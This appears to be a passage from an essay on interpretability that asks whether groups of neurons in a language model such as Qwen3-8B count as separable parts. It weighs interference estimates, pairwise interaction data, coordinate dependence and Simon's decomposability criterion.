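It is not obvious how a language network would score. In Qwen3-8B's stream of 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. But if all 442,368 neurons wrote to the stream in random directions and with equal strength, their combined effect on a neuron near the end would typically be √442,368/64, or about ten, times the effect of a single neuron that pointed exactly the right way. In practice, many neurons are only weakly active, and training can arrange their directions to reduce interference, so the real figure has to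 be measured.

Yavuz's data suggest how such measurements might turn out. Among the neurons he chose for the two-step questions, only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a joint effect that differed clearly from the sum of their separate effects. A gearbox behaves differently, because the other gears achieve little once one is missing. These neurons look more like 12 separate contributors than like a subsystem. However, his selection method favoured neurons that have an effect individually, so it could have missed groups that work only together.

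The answer can also depend on the coordinates. Let a stage of the network double one quantity, p, and triple another, q. The two don't interact at all. If we describe the same stage using s = p + q and d = p − q, it becomes

new s = 2.5s − 0.5d
new d = −0.5s + 2.5d

and now each quantity affects the other. But this doesn't make decomposability a matter of opinion. For some stages there are coordinates that separate the quantities, and for others there are none, and which kind a stage is doesn't depend on how we describe it. The harder problem is that coordinates that separate one layer may not separate the next.

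Of the three positions, Simon's comes closest to answering the original question, because it gives researchers a way to test whether something is a part. For the Lion King group, they would compare how strongly the 18 neurons affect one another with how strongly they interact with the rest of the network. Goodfire's public write-up doesn't report this comparison, or even how smaller subsets of the group behave, so it's still unclear whether the 18 neurons are a part in this sense.
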